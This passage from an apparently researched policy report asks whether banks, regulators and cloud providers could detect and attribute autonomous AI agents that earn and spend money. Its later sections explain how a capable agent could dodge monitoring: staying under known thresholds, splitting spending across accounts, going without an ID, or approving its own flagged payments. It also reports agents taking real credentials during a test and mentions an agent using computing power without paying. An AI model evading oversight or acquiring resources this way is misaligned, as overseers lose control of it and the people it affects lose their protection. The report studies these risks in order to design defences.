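Since 3 January 2018, the European Union has required firms to record in one field who or what made the investment decision, and in another who or what controlled how the order reached the market. If a fund manager decides to sell and a program chooses the timing, the first field contains the manager's code and the second contains the program's. If a program also made the decision, both fields contain program codes.

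This comes closer to attribution than anything on an ordinary bank statement, and some proposals for identifying AI agents use a similar idea. But the firm assigns the code, and the code doesn't show how the program works or whether anyone supervises it.

### Knight Capital

The SEC's market access rule also requires brokers to have automatic controls to block erroneous orders, and orders above preset financial limits, before they reach an exchange. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted it that November. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011.

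Knight Capital, a large US broker, had been subject to the rule for more than a year when it lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. It had installed new code incorrectly, which reactivated an old, defective function in the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The program no longer detected when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more. According to the SEC (2013), Knight sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

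Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute the program ran. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the program. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

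Knight had financial limits, but it had not connected them to the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating. The SEC also found that Knight, in its reviews, had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without considering what might go wrong. In October 2013, over 14 months after the failure, the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

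The risk of losing its own money already gave the firm a much stronger reason than a fine to get its controls right. A company whose AI agent harms strangers, or quietly makes a profit, would have less reason to be careful.

### Quick pauses and slow data

The first new restriction came much sooner than the audit trail. On 10 June 2010, the SEC approved rules to pause trading in an S&P 500 company's shares if their price moved 10% or more within five minutes (SEC, 2010). It extended the pauses to about a thousand companies and some funds on 10 September, nearly three weeks before it published its explanation of the crash (SEC, 2010, later release).

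| Event | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading reaches about a fifth of volume | 2005 | About 5 years before |
| Flash crash | 6 May 2010 | |
| SEC approves pauses for single shares | 10 June 2010 | 35 days |
| Regulators publish their final report | 30 September 2010 | 147 days |
| SEC adopts the market access rule | 3 November 2010 | 181 days |
| SEC adopts the audit-trail rule | July 2012 | 2 years, 2 months |
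| Police arrest Sarao | 21 April 2015 | Almost 5 years |
| European algorithm marker takes effect | 3 January 2018 | 7 years, 8 months |
| Audit trail fully operates | 15 July 2024 | 14 years, 2 months |

The longest delay was the 12 years between the audit-trail rule and a complete system. The SEC told the exchanges, which compete with one another, to design the database together, and did not approve their plan until November 2016. Counting from 2005, regulators took more than 19 years to get the data they wanted.

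Under the earlier growth model, an activity by AI agents that doubled every four months would grow by only about a fifth in 35 days, the time between the flash crash and the SEC's approval of the pauses. In 53 months, it would grow from $10,000 a month to $100 million a month. Fifty-three months after the crash, in late 2014, the SEC was still two years away from approving the plan for the audit trail.

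The SEC has since cut the system back. In 2016 it expected the system to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). One reason was that the database received 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the planned volume. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

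Some of the cuts reduce what investigators can see. To protect customers' privacy, the SEC no longer requires the database to hold their names and addresses. Investigators can still follow one customer's trades by code, but must ask a broker who the customer is. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that the exchanges may also delete data after three years. Sarao was arrested almost five years after the crash. He traded futures, which the database doesn't cover, but a similar investigation into shares could start after the records had been deleted.

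Further changes are likely. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* notes that the SEC has asked whether it should replace the audit trail altogether, and in August 2026 the agency's chairman called for fundamental changes.

### Would AI agents be harder to follow?

Regulators had advantages with automated trading that they would not have with AI agents in general. Every share order already passed through a licensed broker, which knew its customer, and the SEC could demand the broker's records. There were also few enough exchanges for one rule to cover them all. An AI agent can switch between cards and stablecoins, paying through companies that have never shared data, so a complete record of agents' payments might take even longer to build.

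However, much of the audit trail's delay had little to do with technology. The exchanges and brokers argued about costs and privacy, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how to pay for the system. A government that treated the matter as urgent could probably have moved faster. The E-mini analysis also suggests that activity is much easier to study when fewer places hold the data. Agents that all run on one developer's servers might be almost as easy to study as a contract on one exchange, whereas agents spread across many banks and wallets would be harder, as shares were in 2010.

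The trading pauses are the most encouraging part of the comparison, because they worked without anyone knowing who was trading or why. A limit on how fast any account can spend could work similarly, and some people have proposed such circuit breakers for AI agents. But exchanges could build the pauses quickly because they knew exactly what to measure. A falling share price is public, and a pause does little harm if the alarm is false. An agent's honest earnings produce no similar signal, and a limit on each account would miss activity split among many agents.

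Regulators acted before they understood the crash, and this also had drawbacks. The SEC later replaced the pauses with a system that blocks trades at prices outside a band around the recent price and can still pause trading. On 24 August 2015 this system paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds, and many traders complained that the pauses made it harder to work out what the funds were worth.

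Privacy might be an even greater obstacle to tracking AI agents than it was to tracking share trading. Customers' names were removed from the audit trail even though it covered only orders for shares and options. To follow an agent from one company to another, an investigator would need a similar record of everyday payments, which would also show where people shop, which doctors they see and what causes they support.

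## What banks and financial supervisors can see today

Banks, tax offices and company registries already hold much of the information an investigator would need, but each holds a different part of it. They collect it mainly to detect crime and unpaid tax, so it is less clear what they would learn about an AI agent that breaks no law.

### A lawful business, step by step

Suppose Dana, in Ohio, starts a company that translates product descriptions for online shops. An AI agent finds the customers, sets the prices, does the translations and buys the computing power it needs. The business is honest and pays its taxes. After six months it takes in $10,000 a month, and Dana has stopped checking what the agent does.

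Dana first registers the company with the state. The state records the company's name and someone who can accept legal papers for it, but may not record its owner. She then applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, for a tax number for the company. Her application must name a "responsible party", who must be a person with their own tax number. The IRS therefore has Dana's name from the start, but the form has no question about who or what will run the business.

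Under earlier US rules, Dana would also have had 30 days to report herself as the company's beneficial owner to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects data on financial crime. A beneficial owner was any human who ultimately owned at least a quarter of a company or had substantial control over it. FinCEN had expected about 32 million companies to file, but in March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there.

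The exemption makes it slower to find a company's owner, which is one part of attribution. It doesn't affect whether anyone learns about the agent, because a beneficial owner is by definition a human. The United Kingdom has a public register of people who own more than 25% of a company, and it began phasing in identity checks on them in November 2025. If Dana's company were British, anyone could quickly find her name there, but they would learn nothing about the agent. EU countries keep similar registers, though a 2022 court ruling struck down the rule that opened them to everyone.

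Next, the company needs a bank account. The bank must record the company's name, address and tax number, and verify the identities of its main owners and one person who controls it. The bank keeps this information for five years after the account closes. Authorities don't automatically receive a copy, but they can demand one. FinCEN can also ask thousands of banks at once whether they have dealt with a particular suspect, and the banks normally have two weeks to search their records.

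These searches start from a name, and nobody can ask banks for a list of accounts run by software because banks don't record which accounts those are. At a conference in June, two industry leaders said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

Most of the company's income arrives through a card processor, which records every sale and sends the IRS a yearly form with the total for each month. The form doesn't show who did the work. The form covering a sale in early January 2026 is due by 31 March 2027, almost 15 months later. In that time, activity that doubled every four months would grow about 13-fold.

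### When a bank has to report a customer

The bank also watches the account for signs of crime. An American bank must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report if it suspects that transactions totalling $5,000 or more involve illegal money, or if they are unusual for the customer and have no reasonable explanation. It must file within 30 days of noticing the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. British firms must report suspicions to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable, whatever the sum.

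In both countries, the amount alone does not trigger a report. Dana's company takes in $5,000 about every two weeks, or roughly $10,000 a month, from selling translations. That is an ordinary business, so the bank would have nothing to report. The same would be true at $1 million a month if the business had grown steadily.

Some of the agent's habits might look odd, such as paying suppliers at four in the morning. Someone at the bank might phone Dana, who could truthfully say that the company sells translations. Her answer would probably satisfy the bank, even though she might not have thought about the account in months.

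Even if the bank filed a report, it might not lead anyone to the agent. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in its 2023 financial year, about 12,600 a day. The form has boxes for names, accounts, amounts and internet addresses, but none for whether software chose the payments, so the bank would have to mention this in its written description.

FinCEN could issue a short notice asking banks to include a standard phrase in reports about AI agents, so that its staff could search for them. It did this for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in November 2024. The phrase would help only where a bank had already recognised an agent. The public still wouldn't see the reports, because they are confidential, and a bank cannot tell even the customer about them.

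### Computing power and cryptocurrency

The cloud company that rents computers to the agent may see more of its activity than the bank does. The company knows the account holder's name, which card pays the bills and how much computing the account uses, and it may be able to tell from its logs that a program placed the orders. But many ordinary businesses let programs rent extra servers at busy times, so automated orders would not stand out.

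American cloud companies, unlike banks, have no general duty to identify their customers. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring them to identify foreign customers, but the rule would not have covered Dana.

If some of Dana's customers pay in stablecoins, she may use a cryptocurrency exchange to convert the coins to dollars. Exchanges must identify their customers much as banks do. In the United States, they must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more and pass the sender's details to the next firm on transfers of $3,000 or more. Since December 2024, the EU has required such details on transfers of any size between crypto firms. For transfers above €1,000 to or from a private wallet, a firm must also check whether its customer controls that wallet.

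A July 2025 law will give stablecoin issuers in the United States similar duties, and it requires them to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order. These rules apply to firms, so they link Dana's name to the money once it reaches an exchange or an issuer's own customer accounts, but they don't require anyone to record that an agent earned it.

| Step | Main record in the United States | Who holds it | When an authority sees it | Does it show that software decided? |
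|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the company | Company name; tax number linked to Dana | The state; the IRS | Immediately | No |
| Reporting the beneficial owner | None since March 2025 for American companies | Nobody | Never | No |
| Opening an account | Identity of the company and its owners | The bank | When it asks | No |
| Receiving income | Each sale; monthly totals | The card processor; the IRS has the totals | Up to about 15 months after a sale | No |
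| Behaving suspiciously | Suspicious activity report | The bank and FinCEN | 30 or 60 days after the bank notices | Only if the bank adds it |
| Buying computing power | Account details and usage logs | The cloud company | When it makes a legal demand | Logs may suggest it |
| Exchanging cryptocurrency | Customer's identity and transfers | The exchange | When it asks, or in a suspicious activity report | No |

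An investigator who started with a suspicious account could therefore find Dana quickly, but anyone trying to count businesses like hers would have almost nowhere to start.

### What supervisors measure

Financial supervisors, the public bodies that license and inspect banks and similar firms, have begun to collect data on AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates their work but cannot issue binding rules, asked its members about this in early 2025. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected some data, usually through surveys, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

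Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Between two yearly surveys, activity that doubled every four months would grow eightfold, and activity that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold. The answers can also be hard to compare. For example, some firms call a model they bought and then modified "third-party", while others call it their own.

The Financial Stability Board suggested using direct indicators and proxies. Direct indicators measure what the supervisor wants to know, such as the share of banks that use AI for lending or how far they let it make decisions automatically. Proxies provide only indirect evidence, such as how many AI patents banks file or how many AI specialists they hire.

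The FSB had only proxies for some risks. It found no direct measure of how AI models interact in markets, where similar models might all sell at once. It also had difficulty naming specific indicators for misaligned systems. It suggested that authorities find out how autonomous the AI models in important markets are, which comes closest to the question of whether people still make the decisions.

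The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, published their latest survey in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. TechCentral (2026) reports that an earlier survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put the figure at 52%, and that more than half of those firms were still running pilots. The two surveys covered different firms, so the gap doesn't show how fast adoption grew.

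Both figures cover only financial firms' own agents. A bank that has none could truthfully answer "none" even if ten thousand of its customers were like Dana.

### Human approval for large payments

In June 2026 the FSB published 12 draft practices for the boards and senior managers of financial firms and asked for comments by 22 July (FSB 2026). According to TechCentral, the FSB warned in the draft that AI agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly.

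The draft suggested that firms consider requiring one or two people to approve agents' payments above certain amounts. It also suggested an audit trail of agents' transactions and limits on their direct access to payment systems, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. If a bank set the amount at $10,000, its agent could pay a $4,000 invoice alone, but a $40,000 invoice would have to wait for an employee's approval. The audit trail could show which payments the agent had made without approval, information that is missing from Dana's records.

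A limit on each payment wouldn't limit the total, so the bank would also need to cap what an agent could spend in a day.

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. It now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also removed a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", with similar checks on their identity and access.

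This change seems sensible. A manager who has watched an employee pay invoices correctly for a year can reasonably expect the same next year. But an agent's behaviour can change as soon as it receives a new tool or prompt, as the final guidance notes in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

The guidance isn't binding, and American authorities disagree about whether there should be any. Federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance over the year, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

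### Do markets need circuit breakers for agents?

Controls inside each firm may fail if many firms' agents react to the same event. Suppose ten firms each have an agent that sells when a price falls by 3%. The rule might be sensible for any one firm, but the first sale could push the price down far enough to set off the next. A supervisor who inspected the firms one at a time might find nothing wrong.

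In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She wants supervisors to ask both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do.

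She presented this as a question to investigate. The Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulated markets to find out which features of agents make them trade in the same direction. Other work could test remedies, such as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The danger is still mostly in the future, because trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

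Breeden thinks the biggest problems for payments are consent and liability. A user who tells an agent to keep the fridge full agrees to hundreds of future purchases, and it may be unclear who should pay if one of them is wrong. She said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people are unlikely to be able to check every action. The FSB's approach partly avoids this problem by asking people to check only the riskier actions. Regulators may have some time to act, since the Bundesbank found that agents' share of payments was still small.

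### The FCA and the limits of its authority

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to study how AI could change everyday financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for people as AI becomes more autonomous. In the first, a person uses AI as a tool. In the next three, people plan with it, choose among its recommendations or approve actions it has prepared. In the last, the person is an "observer" who sets limits and monitors the results while the AI system acts continuously.

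Dana, who isn't watching, doesn't fit on this scale, because even an observer is supposed to watch. The review predicts that few parts of finance will become fully autonomous, and a regulated firm would be expected to keep someone watching. But an ordinary owner can stop watching without telling anyone.

The review found the UK's regulatory framework sound. No firm asked to change the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a financial firm. But Mills warned that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change and firms depend on outside suppliers and other people's agents. He recommended system-wide monitoring to find patterns that no single firm can see, such as those that might appear if many customers' agents kept moving savings in search of better rates.

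The FCA's main authority covers particular financial activities inside the "regulatory perimeter", such as consumer lending and investment advice. General-purpose AI tools can influence people's financial decisions from outside it. According to the review's research, about 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few realise that they would lack the usual routes to compensation.

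A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says the FCA will review its regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what it regulates, within three to six months. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament in October that he was not yet asking for new powers over AI. He thought the perimeter might eventually need to change but saw this as a decision for society and Parliament.

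A British company like Dana's would be well outside the FCA's perimeter, however much its agent earned, because selling translations doesn't require the FCA's permission. A business whose agent gave paid, personal investment advice would normally need permission, even if it had only a handful of customers. The FCA's authority depends on what the business does, not on its size or on whether a human still controls it. Police and courts can act against any business, but they need evidence of a crime or a legal claim.

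The FCA will soon see more through its own AI tools. It plans to use an agent as a "first responder" to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report market transactions, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). Its market data amounts to a billion rows a day. In 2028 it will also take over anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 legal and accounting firms, including firms that provide trust and company services, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). These firms often set up companies for clients, so the new role could bring the FCA closer to businesses like Dana's, though it would supervise the accountant rather than the client.

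Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, also confirmed in October that existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A bank might then have to report that its agent almost sent a large payment to the wrong account. Many AI incident laws leave out such cases because nobody suffered serious harm. A translation company with the same near-miss would not have to report it to the FCA.

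### Agents that belong to customers

On 16 November, financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised similar concerns about AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026). They wanted financial firms to remain accountable for the agents they deploy, and they wanted to know how a firm could tell whether a customer's agent, which the firm doesn't control, had authority to move money.

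Checking this authority would help a bank stop an agent that was using a customer's account without permission. It would be less useful for measuring an agent's independence. Dana authorised her agent, so the agent would pass the check every time, even if she never looked at the account again.

American officials have not settled who should pay when such a check fails. At a hearing described in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, Senator Ruben Gallego asked who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to take a position and said there were still "a lot of unanswered questions". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told lawmakers in September that AI developers should be liable for what they build. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents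 large banks, would rather keep agents out of accounts until the risks are easier to manage.

### Is it enough that somebody is always responsible?

Many supervisors think existing law is adequate, because a human or a company is always responsible for what an agent does. The authorities the FSB interviewed preferred technology-neutral rules (the same rules whatever tools a firm uses) unless AI-specific ones become necessary.

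There are good reasons to hold this view. Dana's company owes its taxes and must honour its contracts whether she, an employee or an agent does the work. Lawmakers don't have to write a definition of "AI agent", which might be out of date within a year. Dana also has a good reason to check on the agent, since she could lose her business if it cheats people.

People can sometimes assign responsibility without attribution, although the usual reply is that they can't. A customer whose translation never arrives can demand a refund from Dana's company without knowing that an agent was involved. The court needs to know which company broke the contract, and existing records establish that well.

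The reply is more convincing when the same problem affects many businesses. Suppose a thousand owners use the same agent, and a fault in it makes each business overcharge its customers by a few hundred dollars a month. Banks and courts would see a thousand small disputes, each with a different company. The developer might be the right party to hold responsible, but nobody would think to investigate it unless someone had recorded that one agent ran all the businesses.

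Attribution also matters when no one is harmed, because satisfied customers have no reason to sue Dana or ask whether she still makes the decisions. The agent could take over more of the market even while the law worked as its supporters say it should. A British bank that deployed the same agent would have a named executive accountable for it, but Dana does not have to tell any authority about hers.

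## Proposals to identify agents and monitor their money

Dana doesn't have to tell her bank that an agent runs her company's account, but a new rule could require it. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Peter Denton suggested using the payment system to watch and restrict AI agents. The blog does not represent the Bank's policy.

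### Payment chokepoints

Many proposals for controlling powerful AI focus on the advanced chips used to train it. Few firms make these chips, and officials can count them and keep them from particular buyers. But chip controls do little about a model that somebody has already trained. Such a model can become much more capable when someone gives it a new tool, which is an example of what the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". Denton thinks money may be a crucial tool, because an agent with money can hire people, buy advertising and rent computers to run copies of itself.

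Payments are practical to monitor and control for some of the same reasons as chips. Officials can measure them, and most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems that can observe and block them. Governments already use these intermediaries to enforce sanctions and money-laundering laws.

Under Denton's proposal, Dana might have to register the account as agent-controlled. The bank could then cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain purposes such as renting servers, and send unusual payments to a person for review. In an emergency, an authority could cut agents off from payments while people kept using their own accounts. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling", because officials could relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated. The proposal could also shorten the response lag, since the authority would have its powers before it needed them.

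Denton accepts that agents could move to cryptocurrency, but he argues that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money. An agent would therefore have to convert its coins at an exchange, and the exchange could stop it. He also expects cryptocurrency networks to develop their own chokepoints, such as large exchanges and stablecoin issuers. An agent that paid cloud companies in cryptocurrency could avoid the exchanges, but the main stablecoin issuers can already freeze coins.

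Denton also claims that AI systems without access to finance cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. This seems too strong, since agents like ROME can use computing power without paying for it. He doesn't expect perfect enforcement and thinks controls only need to make unwanted activity difficult enough.

### What an agent's ID would contain

Applying special rules to agents requires a way to recognise them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has led several papers on this problem. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's running copy with its own history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

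The ID would start with an identifier in two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The EU's marker for trading algorithms also identifies software, but an agent's ID could contain or link to much more information. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including a description of the system, a record of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or were created by it.

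The links between agents would help investigators detect activity split among many small accounts. Suppose one agent starts a thousand others, and each earns $9,000 a month through a different bank account. No single account looks large, but an investigator with all the IDs could trace them to the same parent and find that they earn $9 million a month together. Somebody would still have to collect the IDs from many banks, and this kind of work delayed the share-trading audit trail.

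The deployer, the company that runs the AI system for its users, would issue the ID and send it with the agent's requests to other services. Digital signatures could make an ID hard to forge, but an attacker might still attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. If a fraudulent agent used the ID of someone else's agent, that agent's owner might struggle to prove that it was innocent. Chan and colleagues therefore warn investigators against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

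### Linking the agent to a person

An ID can identify an agent without naming its owner. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a separate step called identity binding, in which someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. They compare this to a car's licence plate, which other drivers can read without seeing the owner's name.

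A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only in certain cases, such as a criminal investigation. This would partly answer the objection that IDs threaten financial privacy. But the records could reveal as much as a full payment history. Attackers could steal them, or a government could demand them for bad reasons.

A sensible compromise would be to require IDs only where the stakes are high, such as for large payments, and to delete the records after a fixed period. This would protect privacy, but partly by giving up the earliest chance to notice uncontrolled activity, which starts small.

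Linking an agent to its owner also doesn't settle whether the owner must honour the agent's agreements. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) notes that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. A bank might know for certain who owns an agent and still disagree with the owner about who should pay for the agent's mistake.

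For Dana's business, an ID would fill some gaps in existing records. Her bank would know that software was choosing the payments, and an investigator could find other companies that used the same system. But neither the ID nor a certificate stating how much autonomy she had authorised would show that she had stopped checking on the agent.

Certificates can even mislead. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that websites certified for their privacy practices by the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. This may be because owners with something to hide have the most to gain from certification.

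### Agents without an ID

An uncontrolled agent would have good reason not to carry an ID, and if it runs on a downloaded model and a private server, it has no deployer to issue one. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic ID service for people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. That would help lawful users, but an uncontrolled agent could probably get an ID just as easily unless the service checked who was asking.

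IDs could still be useful if banks and shops refused automated payments without them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that financial institutions could restrict any agent that has no identifier from a trusted deployer. The agent would then have to get an ID, pretend to be human or find a bank or shop that didn't require one. Pretending to be human might require a stolen login or forged documents, which fraud teams already look for. A missing ID would also become suspicious in itself, like a missing licence plate, but only once nearly all lawful agents had IDs.

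Refusing every unlabelled payment would be hard on lawful users. A small business might have to abandon an agent it had built and rent one from a large AI company on worse terms. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends a milder rule that would let agents without an ID use a service at a limited rate. A limit of ten payments an hour would hardly affect a person, but it would severely restrict an agent that buys data one cent at a time.

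Both rules depend on recognising automated payments. Special channels for agents could help if they were faster and more reliable than ordinary websites, because lawful users would then choose them. In January 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warned that there might be little time to encourage the use of such channels, since agents could soon learn to use websites designed for people. Tools that let an agent control a browser have since become popular, so part of that opportunity may already have passed.

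### Keeping agents' markets partly separate

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider a larger change in *Virtual Agent Economies*, in which agents would trade in their own markets. They call these markets a "sandbox economy" and describe them by how easily events inside can affect the human economy. A completely sealed market would be useless because its agents could never do anything for people, while a completely open one would be the same as letting agents take part in the existing economy, as they do now.

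A separate currency could partly isolate the agents' market from the rest of the economy. Agents might pay one another in credits and convert them to dollars only at certain exchanges, with some human oversight. Suppose agents trade $100 million worth of credits a day but can convert only $1 million without a person's approval. If the credits suddenly lost their value, much of the damage would stay inside the agents' market. An agent that wanted to pay a landlord would also have to use an exchange, where someone could notice it.

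Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single company or government can create this separation. A company that kept its agents inside the barrier would lose business to rivals that did not, and countries would face the same pressure. Their later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), calls for international coordination so that misaligned agents have no safe havens. It seems unlikely that every country would agree, but a smaller group might still achieve a lot if it included the main financial centres. Its members could refuse transfers from unmonitored markets, much as they now block money under sanctions, although this would not affect agents that needed nothing from those countries.

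### Live monitoring and hidden thresholds

*Distributional AGI Safety* is mainly about groups of agents that can do together what none of them could do alone. Checking each agent separately might miss such a group, so the paper proposes monitoring the whole market. Every agent, including any created by another agent, would need an ID tied to its owner's verified identity. Software would track transactions in real time and look for groups gaining an unusually large share of money or computing power.

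The system's response would depend on how serious the problem looked. It might begin by raising an agent's transaction costs or limiting how often the agent could act, and in the worst case it could pause all non-essential activity. The paper also calls for a safe way to restart after a mistaken halt, which would hold up lawful businesses.

A capable agent might learn the thresholds that trigger a response and stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the thresholds to change and to remain hidden from the agents. If the system is known to investigate accounts that spend more than $10,000 a month, an agent can spend $9,900 every month and never be investigated. If the system instead picks a new threshold each month, with every value between $5,000 and $15,000 equally likely, the same agent has a 49% chance of being investigated in any month and a 98% chance within six months.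 It could be certain of avoiding investigation only by spending no more than $5,000 a month.

An agent could also divide its spending among several accounts, so hidden thresholds would work best alongside IDs that let someone total the spending across them. Hidden thresholds are also unfair to lawful owners, who can't be sure of obeying a rule that nobody will reveal. Regulators could make them fairer by publishing what happens after an alarm and how to appeal, while keeping the threshold itself secret. Even then, whoever ran the monitoring system would have a lot of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture it and use it for their own ends.

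### A hundred agents among ten million

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if uncontrolled agents were rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million agent accounts belong to uncontrolled agents. A detector that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
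| Uncontrolled agents | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other agents | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful agents, only about 1% of its alarms are real. The true error rate might be higher, because lawful agents can behave strangely too. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, warns that agents may retry transactions in unexpected ways or send too many payment requests. If the error rate were 1%, there would be about 100,000 false alarms.

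Staff could cope with the original 10,000 false alarms. If each alarm took two hours to check, one run of the detector would create about 20,200 hours of work. That would keep roughly 144 people busy for a month, a small number across all the banks. American banks already file more than 10,000 suspicious activity reports a day. But if the detector ran every day and wrongly flagged a different set of accounts each time, the banks would need about 4,300 people. Shortening the detection lag could therefore be expensive. Staff would also see about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and might start to dismiss alarms too quickly.

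Automatic freezes would be much harder to justify because they would stop about 100 lawful businesses for every uncontrolled agent. If each business took in $10,000 a month, as Dana's does, a three-day freeze would delay about $10 million of lawful income. A freeze might be worth that disruption if the uncontrolled agents were copying themselves every hour, but routine monthly freezes would not be.

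A bank could delay the suspicious payment without freezing the rest of the account. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing flagged activity until the deployer confirms that the user approves of it. If 99% of the lawful owners replied within a day, only about 100 of their accounts would remain under suspicion, along with up to 99 uncontrolled agents. About half of the remaining alarms would be real, so a freeze would be easier to defend. A person would have to give the approval, though, because an agent with access to its owner's email could approve its own payment. Dana would probably approve too, but she would have reviewed one of the agent's decisions.

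Widespread IDs could have a similar effect. If 99% of lawful agents carried valid IDs and no uncontrolled agent did, the bank could run its detector on only the roughly 100,000 accounts without one. It would again get about 99 true alarms and 100 false ones. This advantage would shrink if uncontrolled agents could borrow, steal or easily obtain IDs.

### Warning levels for governments

An alarm about one account isn't enough for a government to judge the overall risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of emerging threats. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and grades the evidence from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5.

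| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several warning signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
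| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and there is large-scale harm |

The 2026 incidents would be hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which suggests Level 1, but they took real credentials from an outside company, which could count as measurable harm and suggest Level 4. Officials could therefore cite the scale either to play down the attack or to justify acting on it.

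Even so, the scale would cover some cases that incident-reporting laws leave out. An agent that secretly kept $5,000 in earnings from an honest business would have acquired resources without authorisation, even if nobody was harmed. The scale would not cover Dana's agent, because she authorised it and could still stop it.

The scale could also shorten the response lag if officials decided in advance what to do at each level. Such a plan might have made it easier for OpenAI's staff to stop the cybersecurity test on 27 June. The Institute for Security and Technology plans to give specific recommendations for reducing the risk in later publications.

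### Identifying cloud customers

Cloud companies could also check on agents, since most agents need computing power even if they avoid banks. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that companies renting out computing power for the most advanced AI should identify their customers, as banks do. *Visibility into AI Agents* builds on this idea, suggesting that a cloud company could ask a customer running a very large number of agents for proof that the agents had IDs or that somebody was monitoring them.

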